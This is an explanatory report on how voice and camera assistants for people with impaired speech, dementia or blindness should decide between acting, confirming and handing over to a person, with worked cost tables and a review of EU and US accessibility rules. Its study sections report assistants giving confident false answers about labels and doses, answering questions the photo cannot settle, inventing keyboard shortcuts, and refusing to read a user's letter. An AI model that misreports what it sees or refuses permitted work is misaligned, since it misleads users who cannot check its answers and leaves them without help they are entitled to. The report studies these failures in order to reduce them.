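*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a general method for deciding whether software should act on a guess. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and either opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing. Each option had one value if the guess was right and another if it was wrong. LookOut weighted these values by their probabilities and chose the option with the highest expected value.

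Let p be the chance that the assistant has understood a spoken command correctly, F the harm from acting wrongly, and M the harm from ignoring a real request.

Let p be the probability that the assistant has understood a request correctly, F the harm from acting on a misunderstood request, and M the harm from ignoring a real one. The expected harm is then (1 − p)F if the assistant acts at once and pM if it does nothing.

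Asking always costs something, because it takes time and effort. Call this c. Let a be the chance that the assistant hears the user's "no" as "yes", and b the chance that it misses a "yes". A misunderstood command then goes ahead with probability (1 − p)a, and a real one gets dropped with probability pb. The cost of confirming is therefore

c + (1 − p)aF + pbM

Horvitz gave asking a single value for each case. Splitting it up shows how much depends on whether the assistant can understand the answer.

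Suppose the woman on the bathroom floor says something that is probably "call for help", and that ignoring a real request would be 50 times as bad as calling her daughter needlessly. The ratio is invented for this example.

| | Call for help | Unlock the door |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of correct understanding, p | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Cost of acting wrongly, F | 1 | 100 |
| Cost of ignoring a real request, M | 50 | 1 |
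| Cost of the delay, c | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "No" heard as "yes", a | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" missed, b | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Cost of acting** | 0.4 × 1 = **0.4** | 0.1 × 100 = **10** |
| **Cost of doing nothing** | 0.6 × 50 = **30** | 0.9 × 1 = **0.9** |
| **Cost of confirming** | 0.5 + 0.02 + 6 = **6.52** | 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.18 = **0.78** |

The assistant should place the call without asking, even though there is a 40% chance that it misheard. Almost all of the penalty for confirming comes from the 6 units for a missed "yes". Adding "Are you sure you want to call for help?" as a precaution would make this user considerably less safe.

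A mistake with the door could let a stranger in, while a missed request only means the user has to ask again. Confirming is the best choice, but by a small margin. If the assistant misses half of the user's "yes" answers instead of a fifth, confirming costs 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.45 = 1.05, and doing nothing is better at 0.9. The two options break even at a miss rate of one in three. The miss rate b is probably higher than average when a command needs confirming, because whatever made the command unclear, such as distance, noise or fatigue, will also affect the answer.

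The formula leaves out a benefit of asking, since a "no" lets the user correct the assistant. It also treats a refusal to unlock the door as a nuisance, but M is far higher than 1 for someone who cannot reach the door and has a paramedic outside.

### Ways to confirm

The question "Do you want to call Anna?" is an explicit confirmation, because the assistant waits for an answer before acting. In an implicit confirmation, the assistant mentions what it understood while moving to the next step, as in "What time should I remind you to call Anna?" A user who hears the right name just answers the question, which saves an exchange. But when the assistant is wrong, the user has to interrupt and explain, which is harder than saying "no". Implicit confirmation therefore suits people who can speak a correction easily, and many people with severe dysarthria or aphasia can't.

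Condado's phone app turns his speech into text and speaks the result aloud in a clear synthetic voice, on average 1.85 seconds after he finishes. He hears the same words as his listener and repeats himself if they are wrong. Condado and Lobo say the listener can usually work out the meaning from context even when the words are wrong, but a door lock can't.

The assistant can also act first and let the user cancel. It says "Calling Anna" and dials, and the user says "stop" if that's wrong. For lights and music this is nearly always the best policy, since the user can reverse a mistake. For the call for help it requires some care. Suppose the user fails to stop a wrong call one time in five. Wrong calls then cost 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08 instead of 0.4. But if the assistant also imagines a "stop" in 5% of real calls, it adds 0.6 × 0.05 × 50 = 1.5, which is far more than it saved. Under these numbers,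 the option to cancel helps only if imaginary cancellations happen less than about 1% of the time. A groan or a burst of television shouldn't be able to end the call, and a longer phrase such as "cancel the call" would be safer than "stop". (The countdowns that some devices run before an automatic call raise the same difficulty.)

Designers also have to decide how the assistant should treat silence after it asks for confirmation. Silence should count as no for the door, but it is better to count it as yes for a call for help, because a person in trouble may be unable to answer. Suppose counting silence as yes cuts the chance of missing a "yes" from 20% to 2% and raises the chance of a wrong call going ahead from 5% to 30%. The expected loss from confirming the call for help is then 0.5 + 0.12 + 0.6 = 1.22 instead of 6.52. Calling at once still has a lower expected loss, but a company that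 insists on asking first can avoid most of the harm this way.

### Asking only for what is missing

Asking only for the missing part, as Siri did when a name was garbled, could also help people with dementia. They tend to pause longer and more often mid-sentence, and assistants mistake the pause for the end of the command. If someone says "Call my..." and stops, a human listener would naturally reply "Your...?" or "Call who?" and let them finish.

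Addlesee and Eshghi (2024), in *You have interrupted me again!*, compared asking a clarifying question with having a language model guess the rest of the sentence. They used 21,000 questions cut off partway and almost 85,000 other incomplete utterances, and found that asking was the more effective way to recover the meaning. They then collected 3,000 clarifying questions written by people and tested whether language models could produce them. Only the larger models could, and only after seeing examples. Those models are now old, so current ones probably need less help. The cut-off sentences were produced for the experiment, and the result does not show how often people with dementia could answer the clarifying questions.

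An assistant can interpret a short answer only if it keeps track of what it asked. *Interacting with Alexa* found that conversational context often got lost between turns, which frustrated the user. If an assistant asks "Call who?" and treats the reply "Anna" as a new search, the user is worse off than if it had not asked. Language models are better at keeping track of context between turns.

A person with aphasia may leave out a word because they cannot find it, so asking them for it is little use. *R-SPEAK, an AI-Based Smartphone App to Enhance Communication* (Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that offers several interpretations of what the person said. The user picks one, and the phone speaks it. Four people with aphasia tried it with prepared questions about booking a holiday and rated it as good. Choosing on a phone requires a screen, but a speaker could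 read out "Call Anna", then "Send Anna a message", and wait after each one for a signal.

Al-Tamimi and colleagues gave people extra time in planning sessions for the app and used yes/no and other closed questions. In 1999, LookOut similarly waited longer for a reply if it estimated that the user probably wanted its help, and longer again if it detected "hmm" or "uh". Both approaches are easy to copy, but they won't help everyone, since some people with aphasia cannot say single words or understand the question.

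### Answering without words

If speech recognition is the weak point, the user can answer the confirmation question another way, such as with a switch. A switch is a large button or a sensor that the user operates with a hand, the head or a puff of breath, so it works however unclear the user's speech is. In the door example, a switch that registers "no" as "yes" 1% of the time and misses 2% of "yes" answers would reduce the expected loss from confirming from 0.78 to about 0.22.

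Condado's app has one large button, which he presses to start recording and again to stop. Because he marks the end of the sentence himself, the app doesn't cut him off when he pauses. A wireless button by the bed could do the same for a smart speaker, provided the user can reach it. People have a history of leaving pendant alarms on bedside tables, which suggests that users often won't be able to reach the button.

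Users can confirm commands from a distance with simple sounds. Humming once for yes and twice for no requires far less control than saying a word, and the assistant has to distinguish only two patterns. Knocking on the floor would work for someone who has fallen and cannot speak loudly. The patterns should be hard to produce by accident, since the assistant could mistake a cough for a hum, and the user should choose and practise them beforehand.

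Many people with ALS can still move their eyes after they have lost their speech, and can answer by looking at one side of a screen or the other. This requires a camera or eye tracker in front of the face, so it works for someone in bed or in a wheelchair with the equipment attached, but not for someone lying on the bathroom floor.

These signals help only if the assistant offers them at the right moment. With a two-second prompt such as "Say yes, or knock twice," the assistant can tell a user whose voice is failing that she has another option.

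### When the numbers are guesses

One objection to the cost rule is that nobody knows M or F, and p comes from a confidence score that may be wrong. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the recognizer is right. For example, about 90% of the commands it rates at 90% should be correct. In the Speech Accessibility Project's challenges, teams are graded on their transcripts and, in the second challenge, on speed, but not on their confidence scores, so a team can win with poorly calibrated ones.

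The scores are probably too high for people with impaired speech. A score of 90% would look almost perfectly calibrated overall if it were right 92% of the time for 95 users in a hundred and 50% of the time for the other five. Those five could well be the people with severe dysarthria, since error rates vary so much with severity. For them, the true p in the door example is 0.5. Confirming then has an expected loss of 2.7, compared with 0.5 for doing nothing, so the assistant shouldn't offer to unlock the door. Small tests also tend to underestimate errors. Nguyen and colleagues found that errors on the hidden test were 1.29 times as high as on their own panel of 41 people, partly because a small panel contains few of the speakers who are hardest to recognize.

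An assistant can adjust its confidence ratings for each user by recording which commands that user accepts or rejects. If it rated 50 commands at 90% and the user rejected 20 of them, its 90% ratings were correct only 60% of the time for that person. The record takes time to build up, and misheard answers will distort it, but it is a much better guide than an average over everyone else.

How much the errors matter depends on the command. For the call for help, even if p were 0.3 instead of 0.6, acting would have an expected loss of 0.7, against 3.5 for confirming. Acting is the best choice whenever p is above about 4%. With p at 0.6, a needless call would have to be 17 times as harmful as assumed for asking first to be worthwhile. It could be that harmful if the call went to an emergency call centre instead of a daughter, so the guess about F deserves more thought in that case.

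The door leaves much less room for error. Asking is the best choice only when p is between about 88% and 99.7%, and the example is near the bottom of that range. As Horvitz pointed out, designers or users can set such thresholds directly without working out how bad each outcome would be, and LookOut let its users do so. A person who lives alone and cannot get to the door may sensibly choose a lower threshold than the manufacturer would, and should be able to set it by voice.

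## Handing over to a person when a blind user's camera assistant is unsure

A blind man who photographs a box of tablets and asks for the dose can't tell whether the assistant has read it correctly. The assistant can understand his question and still read 100 mg as 200 mg. Asking users to confirm what they said can catch a misheard command, but it won't catch this error. He needs a better picture or somebody who can see the box.

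Camera assistants such as Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI describe a photo aloud and answer follow-up questions about it. Others work on live video. Guided Vision, part of Google's Gemini Live, describes what an Android phone's camera sees, according to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026). *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) describes ScribeMe, which gives a running commentary through smart glasses.

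In remote sighted assistance, a person looks through the user's camera over a video call. Be My Eyes, the company behind Be My AI, connects blind people with volunteers. In March 2026, it reported more than 1 million users and over 10 million volunteers (Be My Eyes, 2026). Its rival Aira uses trained interpreters. Both companies offer an AI assistant and human helpers in the same app, so a user can move from one to the other without a second device.

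A blind person alone at home may have no way to read a printed label except with a phone's camera. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) reviews research showing that blind users cannot independently confirm what an AI tells them about an image, and that some overestimate its reliability. Nothing therefore alerts the user when a fluent answer is wrong.

### How often the answers are wrong

For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a camera assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which 20 blind and low-vision people used for two weeks in late 2024. Of its opening one-sentence descriptions, 91.8% contained nothing false. The assistant did much worse on follow-up questions. Of the 549 questions answerable from the photo, it got 311 (56.6%) fully right, gave false information in response to 122 (22.2%) and declined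 to answer 59 (10.8%).

Text caused the most trouble. The assistant gave 118 answers to questions about text, and 54 of them (46%) contained something false, such as a wrong address, cooking time or dose. Participants still rated the assistant's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had any blue mould. The assistant replied that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see some.

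GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones probably read labels better, but their accuracy still depends on the quality of the photo. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four models on 1,859 photos blind people had taken of household products. The best model, GPT-4.1, correctly identified 98% of the products in clear photos. This fell to 75% when the photo was blurred, badly framed or rotated, and to 69% when it had several of these flaws.

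Garg and colleagues kept only photos that most sighted reviewers could describe, so a sighted helper could probably have identified most of the products that the model got wrong. This is a strong argument for handing over to a person.

### Questions the photo cannot settle

Sometimes a photo doesn't show the answer because the print is too small or the label is on the other side. *BLaVe-CoT* (2025) reports that sighted workers found about 28% of the questions in VizWiz, a collection of blind people's photos and questions, difficult to answer. Assistants should decline such questions, but many answer anyway.

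*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested three commercial models on 300 questions about photos, half of which could not be answered from the photo. The models declined to answer only 16.3% of the unanswerable questions, but flagged 94.9% of them when asked whether each question was answerable. An assistant could run this check before every answer.

The check also flags questions that the model could have answered. The table below applies He and Chen's results to 100 questions, 28 of them unanswerable, and assumes that the assistant hands every flagged question to a person.

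| Model | Unanswerable questions flagged | Answerable questions flagged by mistake | Hand-overs per 100 questions | Unanswerable questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.4% | 9.9% | 32 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.7% | 23.2% | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.7% | 61.6% | 72 | 0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 would miss almost nothing, but it would send its user to a person for nearly three quarters of questions, usually unnecessarily. Rates in real use would differ because blind people did not take these photos, He and Chen deliberately kept difficult questions, and all three models are smaller, cheaper ones. The check would probably also miss the errors Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues counted, in which the model misread a photo that showed the answer.

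### Checking an answer without sight

Blind people check image descriptions by using other senses, retaking the photo from a different angle, or running the same image through several apps, according to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025).

People can tell a can from a bottle by touch, but not one can from another. In Garg and colleagues' survey of 86 blind and low-vision people, one respondent, whose husband is very allergic to canned peaches, had an app identify canned pears as canned peaches. Garg and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which blind participants noticed only half of a recognizer's mistakes with groceries, even after several attempts.

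A second photo helps if the first was blurred, and most respondents said they usually needed two or three photos. But the user has to know what to change, and respondents were, on average, only slightly to somewhat confident that they knew why a photo had failed. The Seeing AI app beeps to guide a barcode into view, which some respondents liked and others compared to a game of hot and cold.

A second app can expose a mistake by giving a different answer. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because both may have misread the same blurred photo, just as a repeated voice command often fails for the same reason it failed the first time.

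Users can also catch some errors through memory and common sense. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) describes how a Be My AI user who suspects an error, such as a palm tree in a cold region, can ask a remote sighted assistant to check. This works only if the mistake is implausible, so it wouldn't catch a 100 mg dose misread as 200 mg, since both are plausible.

More than half of Garg and colleagues' respondents said they rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person, and 45% mostly relied on AI alone to read medication labels. One respondent noticed an error only because a prescription was taking too long to finish, and then called the pharmacy. Others preferred Script Talk, which reads a radio tag on the medicine rather than relying on a photo.

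### Looking for a stain on a blanket

*(Computer) Vision in Action* (Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI and a person on the same task. A blind woman in Denmark, whom the paper calls Laura, had spilled liquid on her bed and wanted to know whether and where it had stained the blanket. She tried ChatGPT's voice mode with her phone's camera on and then called a Be My Eyes volunteer.

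With ChatGPT, Laura did all the camera work. She pointed the phone, asked what was visible, and held still. ChatGPT replied that the area looked clean and that she was "good to go". While it was still talking, she moved the phone and pushed clothes aside, and then she asked about the next spot. She did this four times. ChatGPT never suggested a better angle or a way to search, and it did not find the stain.

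The volunteer, whom Rudaz and colleagues call Morgan, couldn't see a stain at first either. When Laura's hand came into view, Morgan told her to feel around, then stopped her and asked her to back up a little. Morgan had her touch the camera and put her hand on the blanket directly beneath it, so Laura could feel where Morgan was looking. Morgan then asked her to move her hand to the right, and said "right there" when it reached the spot. Laura scratched it with her fingers, and Morgan confirmed it was the stain.

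Morgan could see when something was going wrong and correct her instructions mid-sentence. ChatGPT spoke only after Laura had spoken. Most voice agents likewise wait for a silence before replying and do not react to changes in the picture. If the stain had come into view while ChatGPT was talking, it would not have interrupted itself to point out the stain.

The two recordings cover only one woman and one stain, and Laura had already practised on the blanket before Morgan saw it. Rudaz and colleagues offer them as illustrations from larger collections, and a newer or differently designed agent might give more guidance. Still, Morgan succeeded by directing the camera, which she could not have done with a still photo.

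### Shortcuts that did not exist

Wrong instructions are often easier to notice than wrong descriptions, because the user can try them. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents AskEase, an assistant that gives screen reader users step-by-step help with computer programs. Twelve blind participants each tried unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel. They completed an average of 1.5 of 2 tasks with AskEase and 0.5 of 2 with their usual tools.

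AskEase sometimes invented keyboard shortcuts or told users to select elements that did not exist. In a test with Chrome's "Do Not Track" setting, it gave menu paths that were not there. Chen and colleagues had instructed the underlying model to say when it was unsure instead of guessing, so such an instruction is evidently not enough.

A user who presses a shortcut the model made up and hears nothing useful at least knows that something is wrong, and can press a key for further help. AskEase sends the model a screenshot, the keys the user pressed, what the screen reader said, the conversation so far, and the step where the user got stuck. Two of the researchers tried 45 tasks with the display off. They completed 18 with the first set of instructions and another 25 after one to three requests for further help.

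Some wrong instructions are harder to notice. AskEase also suggested an Excel formula that referred to the wrong cell, which can return a believable number.

### The hand-over, step by step

When a blind man asks the assistant what dose of his tablets to take, it has to decide whether to involve a person. Doubt is an obvious reason to do so, but the assistant can't rely on it alone, since GPT-4o gave confident-sounding answers even when text was unreadable. It should also consider how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose it reads a label correctly 95% of the time, and count the trouble of calling a person as 1. If a wrong dose is 100 times as bad, the expected harm from trusting the assistant is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is more than the trouble of a call, so it should offer one. If he asks about the colour of a sock and a mistake has a harm of 2, the expected harm is only 0.1, so a call isn't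 needed. The assistant should also offer a person after a second failed photo, and whenever he asks for one.

Next, the assistant has to tell the man what is wrong and what he can do about it. Saying "I can read the name but not the dose, because the right edge is out of the picture", rather than "The photo is unclear", lets him move the box and try again. One of Garg and colleagues' respondents complained that "you have to tell someone how to fix it", and added that many people who have been blind since birth have no experience with photos. The message should also be short. Mirchandani (2026) reports in *AI can describe a picture* a University of Maryland finding that Be My AI often gives blind users lengthy answers instead of the specific information they need. If he wants a person's help, the assistant should tell him who will answer and that they will see through his camera, then wait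 for him to agree.

The helper needs the user's question, the detail in doubt and a list of what the user has already tried, so that the user doesn't have to start again. AskEase's record of recent steps is a good model. The assistant should withhold its own guess until the helper has looked, because a helper who has just been told that a label says "200 mg" may see what they expect.

Whether to send a photo or start a video call depends on what went wrong. Aira users can ask an interpreter to check an AI description, and according to AppleVis' *Access AI from AIRA Explorer*, they get back either an "OK" or a revised version. This is enough if the photo is good but the description is doubtful. If the photo cuts off the dose on a medicine box, the interpreter cannot see it either and needs live video to ask the user to turn the box.

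While a blind user waits for a person to take over, he needs to hear that the call is still in progress, because he cannot tell a silent queue from a dropped call. A quiet tone every few seconds would do, along with an occasional spoken update and a way to cancel. If he has asked about a medicine dose, the assistant should not offer its best guess while he waits, since he might hang up and act on it.

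AppleMagazine's *Be My Eyes app allows sighted volunteers to help blind people* reported a typical wait of around 15 seconds when the service had 3.5 million volunteers and almost 200,000 users. The number of users has since grown faster than the number of volunteers, from about one for every 18 volunteers to one for every 10. The app alerts several volunteers at once and connects the first to accept, so the wait may still be short.

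If nobody answers within a minute or so, the assistant should say so and try someone else, such as a paid interpreter, a relative or the pharmacy. If they don't answer either, it should tell the user plainly that nobody has checked the dose and that he shouldn't rely on its earlier reading. He can then leave the tablets alone until somebody can look. The worst thing the assistant could do is repeat its original answer after the failed call, because he could easily mistake it for the helper's.

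If the phone's battery dies or its internet connection drops, a blind user loses both the assistant and the handover to a person. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A radio tag with its own reader would still work.

Aira has also tried a design that needs no hand-over. Braille Monitor (2025) describes a pilot of a live AI interpreter based on Google DeepMind's Astra model, and Aira's *Introducing Project Astra* states that a human interpreter monitors every session. The interpreter is already watching when the AI makes a mistake, so the user does not have to notice it or wait for a call. The drawback is that a person has to watch every session, even though nothing is wrong the great majority of the time.

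### Privacy, cost, delay and independence

A human helper sees whatever the camera sees. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 55.8% of respondents said they would mostly or always use only AI when personal privacy mattered most, often because they would be embarrassed to discuss the matter with a person. When data privacy mattered most, 46.5% leaned towards a person, since a company may store the photo. One respondent called the choice between a stored photo and a person who might copy down the information "a catch-22". More than half preferred a person when safety was the main concern.

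Be My Eyes' *Respect, Trust, and Scale* condemns volunteers who posted videos of their calls online, violating the service's terms. For sensitive calls, users can set up a private group of friends or relatives, which protects them better from strangers. But a small group is less likely to have someone free to answer, and some people would rather show something private, such as a pregnancy test, to a stranger than to someone they know.

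An assistant that refuses to read a sensitive document can also create a privacy problem, because a blind user then has to show the document to someone else. Sensitive content is therefore a poor reason to hand over to a person, provided the assistant can read it accurately. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study, GPT-4o declined to read one participant's letter but read another's in full, including details of his salary.

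Cost need not prevent a handover to a person. Be My Eyes offers free volunteers at any hour, and Aira's *In Case You Missed It* announces free AI descriptions with the option of human verification. For live help from trained interpreters, Aira gives users some free minutes and then sells paid plans. Companies sometimes pay for help with their own products. Be My Eyes (2026) announced in August that customers of the phone company Tracfone could reach its trained specialists by live video.

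Handing over can also save time. Nearly half of Garg and colleagues' respondents said it took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted from their AI tool, mainly because it was hard to take a good photo. If a volunteer answers in 15 seconds and can say "turn it to the left", the call may well be quicker than another round of photos. In shops, about half of the respondents preferred a person, because a person can often guess where a product is.

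Many blind people value an assistant because they don't have to ask anyone for help. Some of Chen and colleagues' participants had often relied on others and hoped that AskEase would make them more independent. An assistant that calls a volunteer for 72 questions out of 100 would take away much of that independence, and its user would probably learn to ignore its offers, including any about the tablets. It would be better to let him set the rule by topic. For example, he could have the assistant always offer a person for medicines, never for letters, and otherwise only when he asks.

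## Accessibility rules for devices without a screen

A blind user can switch from a camera assistant to a human volunteer because a company chose to offer both. Accessibility law requires companies to offer some alternatives, but it usually lets them count a phone app as one. An app doesn't help someone who is on the bathroom floor without a phone in reach.

### Which speakers the rules cover

The European Accessibility Act, *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), has applied since 28 June 2025 to a fixed list of consumer products and services. The list doesn't mention smart speakers. The closest category is "consumer terminal equipment with interactive computing capability, used for electronic communications services", which roughly means a device for making calls or sending messages. *EAA Scope*, a compliance guide, puts the Amazon Echo and Google Nest in this category because they can do both.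 The law firm CMS, in *German Accessibility Strengthening Act Accessible products in the EU*, warns that the boundaries are unclear and gives smartwatches as an example. The Act therefore probably covers a speaker that can place calls but not one that only plays music and sets timers.

The Act sets goals, and the European standard EN 301 549 turns them into testable requirements. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) reports that version 4.1.1 came out on 2 September 2026. The new version takes legal effect when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, probably on 16 December, and until then version 3.2.1 from 2021 remains in force. Companies don't have to use the standard, but the law will presume that those that meet the cited version comply with the Act.

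ETSI's *Accessibility requirements for ICT products and services* (2025) is the November 2025 draft of the new version of EN 301 549. The *Latest EN 301 549 editorial draft* shows that ETSI, one of the three European bodies behind the standard, kept editing the text after that, so some of the final wording may differ.

The United States has no equivalent law for consumer electronics. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act applies to technology that federal agencies buy or use, so it would cover a speaker in a veterans' hospital but not the one in the woman's hall. The Communications Act applies to companies that make equipment for calls and messages, whoever buys it. Its Section 255 covers telephone service and internet voice services that connect to the public telephone network (interconnected VoIP). Section 716, added in 2010, covers other internet calls and electronic messages, and requires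 only what a company can achieve with reasonable effort or expense.

Neither section applies to a speaker's timers or lights. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces both, can also waive Section 716 for a device designed mainly for something other than communication. A smart speaker could plausibly qualify.

### Functional performance

A functional performance criterion describes what people must be able to do with a product and leaves the design to its maker. Section 508 and the FCC's rules contain lists of these criteria similar to the European one. ETSI notes that differences in ability may be "permanent, temporary or situational", which covers both someone who has just fallen and someone blind since birth.

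| Use | Requirement in the draft European standard | The speaker in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Without vision | If the product has a visual mode, at least one mode that needs no sight | Speech does this, unless a light conveys something that the speech leaves out |
| Without speech | If the product needs vocal input, at least one mode that needs none | Buttons or typing would do |
| With limited manipulation or strength | If the product needs manual actions, alternatives that need no grip or hand strength | Speech does this |
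| With limited reach | Everything needed to operate a free-standing or installed product within reach of all users | Speech works from a distance, but a mute button on a high shelf may not be reachable |
| With limited cognition | Features that make the product simpler and easier to understand and use | Accepting several wordings, or waiting longer for an answer |

ETSI counts whistles and clicks as vocal output, so humming once for yes would presumably not meet the criterion for use without speech, but knocking on the floor would. The criterion for limited cognition has no threshold, so almost any simplification would satisfy it.

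The bigger weakness is that each criterion deals with one limitation at a time. A smart speaker could meet "without vision" through speech and "without speech" through buttons with printed labels, but a blind man who has lost his voice to ALS could use neither. ETSI acknowledges that some people have several needs at once and suggests considering several criteria together, but the draft contains no criterion for combined limitations.

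The physical measurements have a similar limitation. On equipment fixed to a wall, at least one of each type of control must be between 380 and 1,220 mm above the floor. Those figures suit people who are standing or in a wheelchair. A help panel with its only button at 1,220 mm would pass, but the woman on the floor might not be able to reach it.

### Closed functionality

A blind person can install a screen reader on a laptop, and someone who cannot type can plug in a switch, but a typical smart speaker allows neither. ETSI calls this closed functionality, meaning functions whose characteristics prevent users from attaching, installing or using their own assistive technology. A product can have both closed and open functions.

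Since users cannot add what they need, the maker must build it in. Under the draft, a closed product that requires speech input must also accept another form of input. If it uses speech for users who cannot see, they must be able to interrupt and repeat that speech. The maker must provide an audio equivalent for any visual information users need to operate the product, and a visual equivalent for any sound they need.

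A speaker without a screen can hardly meet the last requirement alone. But ETSI allows two devices that work together to meet requirements that one of them would fail, so the speaker can probably pass with a phone app that shows the conversation as text. This is sensible for a deaf user who carries a phone, but it also means a speaker can pass because of an alternative that some of its users don't have.

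One requirement is that users must be able to tell the state of a locking or toggle control by touch or sound, without operating it. On a smart speaker, this would include the button that mutes the microphone, which is a common reason for an assistant not responding. A sliding switch meets the requirement if users can feel its position, but a flat button with a red light does not. Even with a sliding switch, a person in the next room cannot tell whether the microphone is muted.

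### Guidance on errors and timing

*Natural Language Interface Accessibility User Requirements* (2022) contains more practical advice for conversational assistants. It is a non-binding draft by a working group of W3C, which develops web standards.

The working group recommends that a system correct an error automatically only when it can do so very reliably, and that it then ask the user to confirm. Otherwise it should explain the problem and, if there are only a few likely answers, suggest them. A smart speaker might say, "I heard 'call' but not the name. Do you want Anna or Hannah?" Users should be able to save their own phrases as commands and use them on other systems. The group also wants systems to offer several forms of input, such as speech, a keyboard, a switch or eye tracking.

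A system should use confidence scores to decide when to ask for confirmation only if the scores closely track its real accuracy for people with speech disabilities. Developers should establish this in real use. A smart speaker whose confidence scores are too high for people with severe dysarthria would not meet this requirement.

The group advises against limiting how long users have to answer unless there is a compelling reason. If a limit is unavoidable, the system should warn users in advance and let them extend it. Reminders that the system is still waiting should be optional, since they make some people anxious. The FCC's rules for calling equipment similarly require a mode that lets users bypass or adjust response times, where achievable.

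A call for help is a compelling reason for a time limit. An assistant that treats silence as a yes has to stop waiting at some point, but it can still warn the user first, for example by saying "I'll call Anna in ten seconds." The group's advice to confirm irreversible actions suits payments much better than calls for help.

W3C's working group points out that an accessible conversation is not enough if the user has to finish the task somewhere else. Smart speakers, for example, often send people to a phone.

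### Set-up that needs a phone app

The draft European standard exempts start-up only where it needs no action from the user. If someone has to type the Wi-Fi password into an app to connect a speaker, the set-up is covered, and the maker would have to make the app work with a screen reader. Users must also be able to turn on an accessibility feature without relying on a method that excludes the people it is for. For example, a speaker could not require users to turn on spoken instructions with a button that only a sighted person can find.

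This would have helped the visually impaired Echo owners in Pradhan's study who struggled with the app, but not a person with no phone. No clause requires a way to set up the speaker without a phone, and an accessible app would probably satisfy Section 508 too. A maker could avoid the problem by selling speakers already connected to a mobile network, or by letting users pair the speaker with the router by pressing a raised button on each. The second method still requires someone to reach the router.

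### A purchase or security check that ends on a phone

Assistants can recognize a user by voice, which is risky for people whose voices change with illness or fatigue. ETSI's draft forbids a product from relying on a biological characteristic, such as a voice or fingerprint, as the only means of identification. The maker can comply by sending a code to the user's phone, so a rule that protects people with impaired speech could require more of them to use a screen.

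The European Accessibility Act also covers online shops and requires their identification and payment steps to be accessible. But it defines e-commerce as selling through websites and services on mobile devices, so a purchase made entirely by voice on a speaker may not be covered. If the shop asks the buyer to approve the payment on a phone, the approval page must be accessible, but the shop doesn't have to offer another way to approve it.

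Requiring confirmation on a second device helps prevent a visitor or a voice on television from placing an order. A user who cannot confirm an order can usually wait to buy batteries. It would be much worse if a password change signed the speaker out of its account and it stopped working until someone approved the login on a phone. The user would lose calling as well as shopping, and the draft does not prohibit this.

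A safer design would keep calls to a few chosen contacts available while the account is locked. For other actions, the user could set a spoken code in advance. Someone nearby might overhear it, though, and ETSI requires makers to give users of accessibility features as much privacy as other users. A paired button that the user keeps within reach would avoid the risk of being overheard.

### An error message shown only as a coloured light

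ETSI's rule on colour would not have helped Pradhan's interviewee who could not see the Echo's orange light, because the rule only forbids using colour as the sole *visual* way to convey information. A manufacturer could comply by having the light flash in a distinctive pattern, which would help a colour-blind user but not a blind one.

The rule on closed functionality is more useful because it requires sound wherever a user needs visual information to operate the product. ETSI gives error messages as an example, so a speaker that only shows an orange light when it doesn't understand a request should fail. Section 508 is more direct and requires that people be able to perceive status indicators by touch or sound as well as by sight.

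ETSI's specific requirement for spoken error messages covers input errors, such as a wrong code. A lost internet connection is not an input error, and another clause may exempt it altogether.

### Duties during a failure

Under ETSI's draft, the accessibility requirements do not apply while a failure makes a product's ordinary input or output functions unavailable. ETSI calls it best practice to apply them anyway where feasible and safe, but a company can conform without doing so.

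The exemption makes sense for a smart speaker with a broken loudspeaker, which can't announce anything, but much less sense for one that has lost its Wi-Fi. The microphone and loudspeaker still work, so the device could play a stored message such as "I can't reach the internet, so I can't make calls." A maker could argue that the exemption applies because speech recognition, the ordinary input, runs on remote servers. A regulator could answer that the speaker's output is working normally. The exemption's wording allows either reading, and losing Wi-Fi is probably a common fault.

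Section 508 has no matching exemption, but it sets no specific duties for failures. None of these rules requires a speaker to have a fallback, to keep any functions working when the internet fails, or to announce which ones it has lost. Graceful degradation depends on deciding what to save first, but ETSI states that its standard does not rank requirements by importance.

These gaps matter for enforcement because, according to the European Disability Forum's *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out*, the authorities that check products on the market will use the standard as their guide. An inspector who follows it would have no reason to test what a device does when the router is unplugged.

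Cybersecurity law may impose a duty of this kind instead. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, requires makers of connected products to protect the availability of essential and basic functions, including after a security incident. ETSI's *Smart home virtual assistants* (2026) is a draft standard to support that law. Because the law is about attacks, it may do little for a household whose router has broken.

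### Whether to add duties

Companies have little commercial reason to improve how a speaker behaves when its connection drops, because buyers can't easily check this in a shop and the people who rely on speakers most are a small share of customers. Speech Technology's *Natural Language Interfaces That Everyone Can Use* warns that other channels may lack the same information or be unavailable at the time, though designers may assume that anyone in difficulty will use one. Makers could fix some of these problems cheaply before they affect a user who has fallen and can't fix them.

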